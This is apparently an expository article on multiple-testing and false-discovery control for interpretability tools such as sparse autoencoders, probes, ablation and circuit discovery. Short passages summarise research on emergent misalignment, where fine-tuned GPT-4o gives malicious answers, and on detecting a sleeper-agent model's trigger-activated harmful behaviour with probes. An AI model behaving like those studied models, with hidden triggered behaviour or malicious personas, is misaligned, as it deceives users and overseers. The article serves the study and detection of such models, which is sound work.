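# Controlling false discoveries when interpretability tools flag features and circuits

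## What interpretability tools flag and why some flags are false

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how their internal computations produce their outputs. Its mechanistic branch tries to work out which of the numbers a network computes between input and output represent a given concept or drive a given behaviour. A language model computes far too many of these numbers for anyone to inspect by hand, so researchers use tools that search thousands or millions of internal units and flag the ones that seem relevant. Some flags are false, meaning that the unit looked relevant in the data examined but does not actually represent the concept or drive the behaviour.

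Drug developers who screen chemicals for an effect have the same problem. To control it, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of errors among the reported findings. False discoveries matter for AI because developers have begun to use interpretability flags when they assess their own models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with such tools as part of the model's alignment assessment. A false flag in that setting leads investigators to look for a mechanism that does not exist.

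### What the tools report

When a language model processes a text, each layer represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector $h$, a long list of numbers called activations. Single entries of $h$ are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Researchers therefore turned to other units of analysis.

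One such unit comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of $h$ from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\,z.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$ plus a penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ that pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the corresponding column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. Researchers usually guess what concept a latent represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

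In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why GPT-4o starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on narrowly bad material, such as insecure code or wrong advice on car maintenance. For each of the 2.1 million latents in an SAE, they measured how much the average activation rose with fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 candidates. They then steered the model with each candidate, by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The ten flagged latents include a "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction makes the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppresses the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

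A researcher who already has a concept in mind can use a probe instead of a dictionary. A probe is a classifier trained to predict the concept from $h$, and the weights of a linear probe form a direction in activation space. An even simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation on counterexamples from the average on examples of the concept. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and others applied this method to a "sleeper agent", a model trained to have a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on. MacDiarmid's team built the direction from prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Projecting activations onto that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking.

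That is an excellent detector, but the flag "this direction represents the intention to defect" is a stronger claim. MacDiarmid and others suspected that the two groups of activations are so far apart that many directions would separate them. A probe also establishes only that information is present in the activations, and later layers may never use it.

Researchers intervene on activations to find out what the network uses. Ablation sets an activation to zero or to its average, and activation patching replaces it with the value it takes on another input. The researchers then let the rest of the computation run as normal and measure how much the output changes.

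*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which the result of an intervention conflicts with the earlier flag. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A feature-importance method based only on how latents vary with the output had selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked one raised it to 0.403. Guo, Li and Chen chose the example afterwards to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a latent can vary with the answer without having much effect on it.

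Patching can also trace whole mechanisms. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation, with components such as attention heads as nodes and the values that pass between them as edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. One of their test cases is the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the small language model GPT-2 Small continues with a number above 17. ACDC also needs a second set of prompts that lack this pattern, in this case sentences that give no reason to avoid any two-digit ending. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the value at each edge with the value from the second set and checks how much the model's predictions change. If the change is smaller than a threshold $\tau$, it permanently deletes the edge.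 The remaining edges form the circuit. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

Calling a flag false requires a null hypothesis, which states exactly what "nothing to find" means. For a latent and a sentiment label, the natural choice is that the latent's activation is unrelated to whether a sentence is positive or negative. Another possible null hypothesis is that ablating the latent leaves the output unchanged. The same latent can satisfy one null hypothesis and violate another.

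Suppose a latent is, on average, slightly more active on the positive sentences in a sample than on the negative ones. An unrelated latent would also show some difference, because the sample is finite. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, meaning the latent is unrelated to the label. A researcher who flags every latent with a p-value below 0.05 will therefore flag about 5% of unrelated latents, and each of these flags is a false positive. The power of the test is the probability that it flags a latent that is related to the label. Power grows with the number of sentences and the strength of the relation.

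A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the flag has a 5% chance of being false, and in a large search the actual chance can be very far from 5%.

### Screening 32,768 latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, worked with an SAE of a realistic size: 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M. The label was the sentiment of film reviews. Imagine testing every latent in that SAE against the label and flagging those with $p < 0.05$. If no latent has any relation to sentiment, the expected number of flags is

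$$32{,}768 \times 0.05 \approx 1{,}638.$$

This average holds whether or not the latents are correlated. A researcher who reads through those 1,638 latents will find some whose top texts look like praise or complaint, and can easily write a convincing paragraph about them.

Suppose instead that 200 latents are related to sentiment and that each test has 80% power. The screen flags 160 of them and misses 40. It also flags 5% of the other 32,568 latents, about 1,628, which are unrelated to sentiment. The table lists these counts in Benjamini and Hochberg's notation.

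| | Not flagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis true | $U$ = 30,940 | $V$ = 1,628 | $m_0$ = 32,568 |
| Null hypothesis false | $T$ = 40 | $S$ = 160 | $m - m_0$ = 200 |
| Total | $m - R$ = 30,980 | $R$ = 1,788 | $m$ = 32,768 |

In a real analysis the researcher sees only $m$ and $R$. The quantity of interest is the false discovery proportion (FDP), the share of flags that are false:

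$$\text{FDP} = \frac{V}{R} = \frac{1{,}628}{1{,}788} \approx 0.91,$$

with the convention that the FDP is zero when there are no flags. So 91% of the flags are false, although every single test had only a 5% chance of a false positive and a good chance of catching a real effect. The culprit is the ratio of unrelated to related latents. With 2,000 real latents instead of 200, the same rule gives an FDP of about 49%; with 20, about 99%.

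The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected FDP over repetitions of the whole analysis, $E[V/R]$. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false flag, $P(V \geq 1)$. In the screen above, the FWER is nearly 1. Even twenty independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 0.05 level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive.

Bonferroni's correction is the oldest and simplest way to bound the FWER. To keep it at or below $\alpha$ with $m$ tests, flag only p-values of at most $\alpha/m$. Each true null hypothesis then has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of a false flag, there are at most $m$ of them, and the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities:

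$$P(V \geq 1) \;\leq\; m_0 \cdot \frac{\alpha}{m} \;\leq\; \alpha.$$

This argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, which is useful when they concern latents of the same network. But the strict cut-off, about 0.0000015 for 32,768 latents and $\alpha = 0.05$, reduces power. If each test statistic is roughly normal, a latent that an uncorrected test catches 80% of the time has an effect about 2.8 standard errors from zero. From this we can calculate how many of the 200 real latents stricter cut-offs should catch.

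| Cut-off for p | Real latents flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 160 | 1,628 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 62 | 33 | 34% |
| 0.0001 | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| 0.0000015 (Bonferroni) | 4 or 5 | 0.05 | 1% |

Bonferroni's correction makes a false flag unlikely but discards nearly all of the real latents. A cut-off around 0.0001 looks like a sensible compromise here, but only because the example assumes how many latents are real, which somebody running an actual screen does not know.

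A strict correction misses few real effects when those effects stand far above the noise. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which tests candidate links within neural representations, found that Bonferroni's correction accepted the same structures as two methods that bound only the false discovery rate (FDR), so its later experiments used Bonferroni's, the strictest of the three.

These calculations assume that $m$ is known, but in practice $m$ is often larger than it looks. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that engineering researchers who let the data guide their choice of metric, cut-off or subset have in effect run many more tests than they report. So has an interpretability researcher who tries four layers and three SAEs before choosing the pair with the nicest latents. Adjusting p-values also can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. *The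 Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan study of a dead fish, warns that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

### Which error rate to bound

If every null hypothesis is true, any flag makes the FDP equal to 1, so the FDR equals the FWER. Otherwise, the FDR is less than or equal to the FWER. Any procedure that bounds the FWER therefore also bounds the FDR, and a procedure that controls only the FDR can flag more.

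For a screening step the FDR is usually the right target. Benjamini and Hochberg had drug candidates in mind: a screen should pass on as many leads as possible, and the reason to limit the false ones is that they burden the confirmatory work that follows. The search for the toxic persona latent has the same shape. A false candidate among the 1,000 cost some steering runs and then dropped out. If nine in ten had been false, the later stage would have been wasteful, but the conclusion could still have been sound. (A fixed list length like 1,000 caps the number of flags. It puts no bound on the share of them that is false.)

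The case for controlling the FWER is strongest when a conclusion fails if any one of its parts is false, or when it depends on a single flag. Suppose a developer wants to tell a regulator that a particular latent tracks deception in its model, and it chose that latent from a list of 100 with an FDR of 10%. The list should contain about ten false entries. The chosen latent could be one of them, and if the developer chose it because it was the most surprising entry, the risk may well be higher than one in ten. If the developer instead holds the FWER at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the whole list is free of false flags, so it can pick any entry for any reason.

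An FDR of 10% means that the proportion of false flags averages 10% over repetitions of the analysis, so more than 10% of the flags in any one list may be false. For example, a procedure has an FDR of 10% if its lists are entirely correct four times out of five and half wrong the fifth time. A researcher with one list cannot tell which kind it is. Benjamini and Hochberg would have preferred to bound the proportion in every analysis, but they showed that no procedure that ever flags anything can do so, because a single flag makes the proportion 100% when all the null hypotheses are true.

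Three families of method try to improve on a fixed cut-off. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) uses the p-values themselves to set the cut-off, and it keeps the FDR below a chosen level as long as the tests are independent or dependent only in certain ways. Knockoff filters give each latent a synthetic copy that imitates its correlations with the other latents but carries no further information about the label, then flag the latents that outperform their copies by a wide enough margin. Selective inference adjusts p-values and confidence intervals to account for using the same data to choose what to test. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that without this adjustment, scanning many components and reporting the best-looking one gives an interval that is too optimistic.

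## What exactly is false about a false discovery

A flag is a false discovery when its null hypothesis is true, so every error rate depends on the null hypothesis chosen. There are at least three reasonable null hypotheses for a latent and a concept, and often one is true and another false for the same latent. A list with an FDR of 10% under one null hypothesis can therefore consist mostly of false discoveries under another.

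### Three null hypotheses

Write $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ for the activations of the $m$ latents on a randomly drawn text, $Y$ for the label, and $Z_{-j}$ for all the latents except the $j$th. The symbol $\perp$ means statistical independence. The marginal null for latent $j$ is

$$Z_j \perp Y,$$

which means that knowing the latent's activation doesn't change the odds of the label. Correlations and differences in average activation test this null. The conditional null is

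$$Z_j \perp Y \mid Z_{-j},$$

which means that the latent adds no information about the label to someone who already knows all the others. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, adopted this definition for their version of the knockoff filter.

The causal null doesn't involve the label. Let $F(H)$ be some output of the network, such as the log-probability of an answer, as a function of the activation vector $H$. Guo and colleagues write an intervention as an edit $\Delta(H)$ that the researcher adds to $H$. Ablating latent $j$ to zero subtracts its contribution, so $\Delta_j(H) = -Z_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is the latent's decoder direction. The causal null is then

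$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(H + \Delta_j(H)) - F(H)\big] = 0.$$

This null hypothesis is about an average, so it holds for a latent that helps on half the texts and hurts equally on the other half. A stricter version requires no change on any text. The result also depends on which output the researcher measures. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses log-probability instead of accuracy because accuracy loses information near its floor or ceiling.

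The marginal and conditional nulls can disagree in either direction. Candès, Fan and colleagues give the example of two fair coins and a label that equals 1 when exactly one coin lands heads. Each coin alone is unrelated to the label, but the two together determine it. The opposite case is more common. When variables are correlated, a marginal test also flags those that have no influence on the outcome but vary with one that does. Candès and colleagues conclude that the marginal null is the wrong one to test. That is right for anyone who wants to know which latents carry information that the others lack, but it seems too strong for interpretability in general, since someone who only wants a detector for French text can use any latent that tracks it.

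Testing either null does not establish what happens under intervention. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with an activation vector that holds the same number twice, $H = (X, X)$, in a network that uses only the second copy. A probe on the first copy predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising the first copy by one unit will raise the output by one unit, but the output does not change. No amount of ordinary text would reveal this, because the two copies always change together.

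In real SAEs the gap is large. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, Guo and colleagues used the network's gradients to compute the effect of nudging the activations along a latent's direction. The median effect was 3% to 5% of the size that a linear probe implied. They then ablated single latents. Among the ablations that had any effect, the probe correctly predicted the direction of the change in 17% to 35% of cases, counting a prediction of no change as wrong, and the gradients did so in 91% to 97%.

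### Three latents and French text

Suppose the label is "this text is French" and three latents bear on it. Latent A fires on every French text and on nothing else. Latent B is a near copy of A, which fires only when A does but misses 1 French text in 100. Latent C fires on accented letters, which appear in most French texts but also in Spanish ones and in English ones that mention a café. Later layers raise the probability of French words if A or B fires, and make no use of C for this. (The either-or wiring follows a minimal example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.)

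The table lists which null hypotheses hold. A null hypothesis holds when there is nothing to find. In the last two rows, an exact copy of A replaces B.

| Latent | Marginal null | Conditional null | Causal null, latent ablated alone | Causal null, A and B ablated together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | fails | fails, but only 1% of French texts change | fails for the pair: every French text changes |
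| B, a near copy | fails | holds | holds | fails for the pair |
| C | fails | holds | holds | holds: ablating C as well changes nothing more |
| A, when B is an exact copy | fails | holds | holds | fails for the pair |
| B, an exact copy | fails | holds | holds | fails for the pair |

All three latents violate the marginal null, C because accents are more common in French. Only A violates the conditional null. A's activation determines the label, so B and C add no information once A is known, whereas A identifies the French texts that B misses. If A also missed some French texts, accents would help to identify them, and C would violate the conditional null too.

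Ablation gives yet another result. Because B makes up for the loss of A on 99% of French texts, a researcher who ablates one latent at a time will see almost no effect and may conclude that neither matters. Ablating both removes the boost to French words on every French text.

If B is an exact copy of A, neither latent adds any information beyond the other. Flagging either one is then a false discovery under the conditional null, even though both fire on exactly the French texts. A test of the conditional null that made no errors would flag none of the three.

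Candès and colleagues give a statistical example of this problem. A label depends on $X_1 + X_2$, and a third variable is the difference $X_3 = X_1 - X_2$. Any two of the variables determine the other, so all three satisfy the conditional null. Adding even the smallest amount of noise to $X_3$ makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ relevant and leaves only $X_3$ null. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) notes that when variables are identical, there is no unique smallest set of relevant ones.

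Candès and colleagues treat such cases as a subtlety that should not distract anyone. That is harder to accept for SAEs, because training can spread one concept across several latents with dependent activations, as Guo and colleagues note. Near copies also cause problems. In a sample with 1,000 French texts, all the evidence that A adds something to B comes from about ten of them, and a few wrong labels could outweigh it.

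Confusing the nulls leads people to misread published results. Enkhbayar used knockoffs, which test the conditional null, on 512 active latents and described the 75% that the test did not flag as "noise or spurious correlations". Some of them may be, but others may represent sentiment well and go unflagged because the dictionary contains a near copy, or may have a real effect that the test lacked the power to detect.

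*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often marginally flagged latents also have a causal effect. The researchers trained SAEs on four layers of small Pythia models and paired each latent with the next token most over-represented where it fires. They took the 150 latents with the strongest association in each layer, ablated them on fresh texts, and checked whether this hurt predictions of the paired token more than other predictions. Of the 405 latents with enough data, 45% passed. Control latents with similar activity passed the same test on the same tokens only 0.5% of the time. So the marginal flag is informative, but more than half of the flagged latents failed the causal test.

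Some of those failures probably reflect a weak test. When the researchers ablated directions constructed to affect a given token, the test detected 90% of them in two layers, but in the other two the ablation often had the wrong relative effect. When they instead activated latents where they are normally inactive, 65% passed. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera tests the causal null directly by comparing the model's output with and without each latent.

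### Four failure modes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failure modes, including the mix-up between nulls. The table applies all four to the French example. An estimand is the quantity a study actually estimates.

| Failure mode | Example | What a multiple-testing correction does |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, random seed or settings | A latent unrelated to French happens to fire more on the French texts in the sample | Limits how often chance in the sample produces a flag |
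| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted form fits poorly | The network represents French through a combination of forty latents, but the tool considers only one at a time | Nothing |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | "The network runs on A" and "the network runs on B" | Nothing |
| Mismatch between estimand and claim: the study measures something other than what it asserts | A researcher flags C and calls it the French latent | Nothing |

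Even for estimation error, the correction accounts only for sampling variation. It treats the layer, the SAE and the random seed as fixed, so the p-values do not reflect the possibility that an SAE trained from another seed would have produced a different list.

The p-value for latent C is valid. C is related to the label and would remain so in a sample of any size, but the researcher gave C the wrong name. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons with scrambled networks for much of this mismatch, and regards non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems because better estimates do not remove it.

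### Latents that seemed to represent reasoning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., ICML 2026) shows how large a mismatch can be even when the statistics are sound. Several research groups had looked for "reasoning features" by comparing a model's latents on step-by-step reasoning and on ordinary text, then interpreting the latents that differed most. The study tested such latents in 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts.

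They recorded each latent's highest activation on each text, then ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$ (the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups) and kept the top 100. In the 14 main configurations, the average $d$ of these 100 ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, which by convention is a medium to large effect.

No multiple-testing correction would have filtered out these latents. With 1,000 texts in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.045, so a latent at 0.675 is about 15 standard errors from zero. The SAE with that lowest average has 65,536 latents, and Bonferroni's correction for that many tests requires only about 5 standard errors.

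Ma and colleagues then tried to falsify the interpretation. They inserted a few of the words and short phrases that most activated each latent into text that contained no reasoning. If this raised the latent's activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations, and the rise was statistically significant, they counted the latent as driven by tokens to some degree. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each configuration met this criterion. The procedure is biased towards this result because it used the strongest effect from several ways of inserting the words for each latent. Still, many effects were far above the threshold. In Gemma-3-4B at layer 27, for example, 66 of the 100 candidates for one set of texts rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

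The latents that survived then underwent an adversarial test. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, received a latent's top words and some texts that activated it, and proposed what the latent might detect. It then wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they kept their meaning but should no longer activate it. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached at least half of the latent's maximum activation on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. None of the 248 latents that Ma and colleagues examined this way met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and 236 were judged with high confidence to be confounds. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

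The sparsity penalty is a plausible cause of this. Suppose an activation vector during reasoning has a fixed part of size $a$ along one direction, which comes from a recurring cue such as the word "wait". The rest has typical length $b$ and varies from text to text over $k-1$ other directions. Under a sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the best code shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. The cue shrinks by only $\lambda/2$, but the variable part has a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction, so nearly all of it disappears when $k$ is large. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 other directions, the code keeps 64% of the cue's squared length and about 1% of the rest. Ma and colleagues offer this as a motivation for their tests, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

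The criteria are strict, and a determined search would probably find exceptions for many useful latents. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that some latents respond partly to reasoning, or that reasoning is spread over many latents. But their results undermine the claim that any one of these latents tracks reasoning on its own.

They also steered Gemma-3-12B with each of its top three latents, which lowered accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. So two of these latents probably violate a causal null as well as the marginal one, but the claim that they represent reasoning still fails. That claim is about how a latent behaves across paraphrases and imitations, and none of the three null hypotheses is its negation.

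### The argument for error control

Enkhbayar argues for error control with the example of an SAE that has 32,000 latents. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The tool tests very many latents.
2. Most of them satisfy the null hypothesis.
3. Because the sample is finite, some of these latents pass the test by chance.
4. Nobody can reliably pick out the resulting false flags by looking at them.
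5. False flags are costly to whoever relies on the list.

If all five hold, anyone relying on the list needs a bound on the share of its flags that are false. That bound protects the researcher's actual claim only if the null hypothesis is true whenever the claim is false. The reasoning latents did not meet this condition. Their null hypothesis and the claim were both false, so every interpretation on the list could have been wrong even at an FDR of 1%.

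#### Exploratory work

One objection is that false flags aren't harmful, because exploratory research only generates hypotheses and later experiments will weed out the bad ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for much more statistical care in general but explicitly exempts exploratory work.

This objection is correct when the later experiments are actually run and test something the search did not, as steering did for the toxic persona latent. It fails when the list itself is treated as the finding. The groups that looked for reasoning features ranked latents by a contrast and then described the top-ranked ones as features of reasoning, whereas Ma and colleagues recommend treating such contrasts as hypotheses. The objection also fails if the follow-up uses the same texts as the search, since a latent that scored high by chance on those texts will score high on them again.

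#### Unlimited data

A more radical objection is to the premise about finite samples. A drug trial has a limited number of patients, but a researcher can run a language model on as many texts as the budget allows. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* also observes that a fixed input and a fixed intervention fully determine the network's activations and output. Sampling error should therefore shrink to zero, which would eliminate false discoveries.

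How quickly it shrinks depends on the test. For a score between 0 and 1, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives the number of runs that suffices to estimate an average to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$n \geq \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 18,400. Bonferroni's correction for 32,768 latents raises the number to only about 70,400. A marginal test can reach that if labels are easy to get, because one run on a text yields the activations of every latent. Ablation needs a separate run for each latent on each text, or about 2.3 billion runs in total. Labels can also be scarce. One of the two collections of reasoning texts in Ma and colleagues' study has only 1,000 problems. So data are limited for many analyses.

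Where data really are plentiful, the objection proves more than its supporters want. Take $n$ texts in each group and a latent whose true standardised difference is $d$. The expected test statistic is about

$$d\,\sqrt{n/2},$$

which grows without limit unless $d$ is exactly zero. With 640,000 texts per group, a latent with $d = 0.01$ has about an 80% chance of passing Bonferroni's correction for 32,768 tests. That is a difference of one hundredth of a standard deviation.

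Exact zeros must be very rare in a trained network. French and English texts differ in topic, punctuation and length, and almost any latent that ever fires will respond slightly to one of these. The causal null must also rarely hold exactly. Ablating B in the toy example had no effect only because the later layers followed a strict either-or rule. Real layers compute smooth functions, so removing an active latent nearly always shifts the output slightly.

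As the sample grows, a test of exact-zero nulls eventually flags almost the whole dictionary. The list is useless even though hardly any of the flags are false discoveries in the technical sense.

The remedy is to put a minimum effect into the null hypothesis. Instead of $d_j = 0$, the null becomes

$$|d_j| \leq d_{\min},$$

and the test asks whether the estimate exceeds $d_{\min}$, not zero, by more than chance would explain. Suppose $d_{\min} = 0.2$ and there are 20,000 texts in each group, so that the standard error is about 0.01. A latent with an estimate of 0.08 is 8 standard errors from zero, so the exact-zero test flags it even after Bonferroni's correction, but the minimum-effect test does not. A latent with an estimate of 0.28 is 8 standard errors above the minimum and passes both. More data now improve the list, because they separate latents above the minimum from those below it.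 The resulting p-values can go into any multiple-testing procedure.

In their word-insertion test, Ma and colleagues required a significant difference from zero and an estimate above the minimum. That isn't enough, because a latent whose true effect is just below a minimum of 0.2 passes almost half the time, however large the sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* avoids this problem for interventions by certifying an effect only when the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds the chosen minimum.

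Statistics can't supply the minimum, but controls can suggest one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a simulated physics experiment in which a program infers a missing quantity from an imbalance between inputs and outputs. When nothing was missing, a significance test alone raised false alarms over small calibration errors. Requiring the imbalance to exceed the scale of the noise removed these false alarms. When a quantity really was missing, the program still recovered it, estimating 1.192 for a true value of 1.200. For ablations, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes measuring how much any perturbation of the same size at the same place changes the output. The same comparison would help with the steering results for the reasoning latents, because a large enough push in any direction might have lowered accuracy.

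Requiring a minimum effect does not solve the problem of copies. Suppose ablation must change at least 5% of French texts to count. In the original example, where B is a near copy of A, ablating A alone changes only 1%, so A still satisfies the null. The test detects the effect only if the researcher already suspects that A and B belong together and ablates both at once.

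## How activations depend on one another

Latents A and B in the French example fired together on almost every French text. Trained SAEs also contain copies like these, sometimes in large numbers. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE that assigned 593 latents to a single direction in activation space, while a differently trained SAE assigned two. That direction had the highest variance at its point in the network, so reproducing it well reduces the reconstruction error. However, it had no effect on the output after the first token. When such latents fire together, one chance association with the label produces false flags for all of them.

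Most latents have no exact duplicate. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a common measure of duplication, which is the highest cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and any other latent's, averaged over the dictionary. An average of 1 would mean that every latent has an exact duplicate. *C²R* (2026) reports 0.33 for an ordinary SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

### Split and absorbed concepts

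An SAE can also divide a concept among latents that rarely fire together. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". They call this feature splitting and consider it fairly harmless because both latents are easy to identify.

However, splitting is hard to see in a table of correlations. If two latents each fire on a share $p$ of tokens and never fire together, the correlation between their on/off states is $-p/(1-p)$. For $p = 0.03$, this is only about $-0.03$, even though either latent firing rules out the other.

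Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ran into this problem in Llama-3.1-8B. They took small groups of latents known to represent colours, days or temperatures and checked which measures of similarity could recover the groups. Correlations between activations failed, as did cosines between decoder directions. What worked was either the probability that one latent fires given that another does, or an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets. Write $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't. The model is

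$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i a_i s_i\Big),$$

where $a_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires and $J_{ij}$ for the direct link between two latents, given all the others. Latents that fire as a team have positive $J_{ij}$, and latents that divide a concept between them have negative $J_{ij}$. Real dictionaries mix the two. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fire once every ten years, and others for the decade.

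Absorption is related to splitting but less benign. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent in a Gemma-2-2B SAE that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires there instead, and its decoder direction includes a "starts with S" component. Ablating this second latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but ablation no longer had this effect once they removed the "starts with S" component. Absorption occurs because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

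In their toy model, absorption turns a positive correlation between two concepts into a negative correlation between their latents. A general concept is present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one, so the correlation between the concepts is about $+0.40$. After training, the general latent fires only on the 20% of inputs that contain the general concept without the specific one, and the specific latent fires on the 5% that contain both. The two latents never fire together, and their correlation is about $-0.11$.

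Correlated concepts can mix into each other's latents even without such a hierarchy. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), a latent for one concept also contained a positive component of a positively correlated concept and a negative component of a negatively correlated one.

Researchers usually read only the texts that activate a latent, so they can easily miss texts on which it should fire but doesn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to the activating ones. Of 1,347 latents that scored highly for interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts. Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate their latent indistinguishable from texts that do, compared with 83% for genuine examples, so poorly matched texts don't explain the failures. On average, latents in larger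 dictionaries fired on a smaller share of their new texts.

Some SAEs create negative dependence by design. Instead of using a penalty, they keep the $k$ largest values on each token and set the rest to zero, so one latent can become active only if another becomes inactive. The average effect is tiny. If all $m$ latents fire equally often, a fixed number of active latents implies an average correlation of $-1/(m-1)$ between their on/off states, or about $-0.00006$ for the 16,384 latents used in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026). The effect can still matter for pairs that are often near the cut-off on the same tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* loosens the constraint by fixing the number of active latents over a whole batch of tokens.

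Together, these patterns may violate assumptions about how the tests depend on one another, such as the independence or positive dependence required for BH's standard guarantee.

### Thousands of latents from a few hundred numbers

Some dependence is unavoidable because of where latents come from. Before applying the nonlinearity $\sigma$, an encoder computes the pre-activations

$$u = W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}.$$

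In Enkhbayar's SAE, $u$ has 32,768 entries. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses the same layer of Pythia-70M, gives the size of $h$ as 512. That makes 64 latents for every entry of $h$, although Enkhbayar gives the ratio as 8.

If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$, the covariance matrix of $u$ is $W_{\text{in}}\Sigma W_{\text{in}}^\top$, whose rank is at most 512. Given 512 pre-activations with linearly independent encoder directions, we can solve for $h$ and calculate the other 32,256 exactly. The conditional null then holds for practically every pre-activation, whatever the label and however much data we have, just as it held for all three variables when $X_3 = X_1 - X_2$. Keeping only 512 latents, as Enkhbayar did, avoids the exact version of the problem, because 512 directions can be linearly independent in 512 dimensions.

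The usable dimension may be smaller still. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured it with the effective rank. They divided the singular values of a matrix of activations by their sum, to get shares $p_k$, and computed

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

The effective dimension of the activations equals the full dimension when they vary equally in all directions, and falls as the variation concentrates in a few. It was around 90% of the full dimension for the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, but only about 60% for the outputs of attention layers. The input to an SAE on attention outputs therefore has fewer independent sources of variation than its size suggests.

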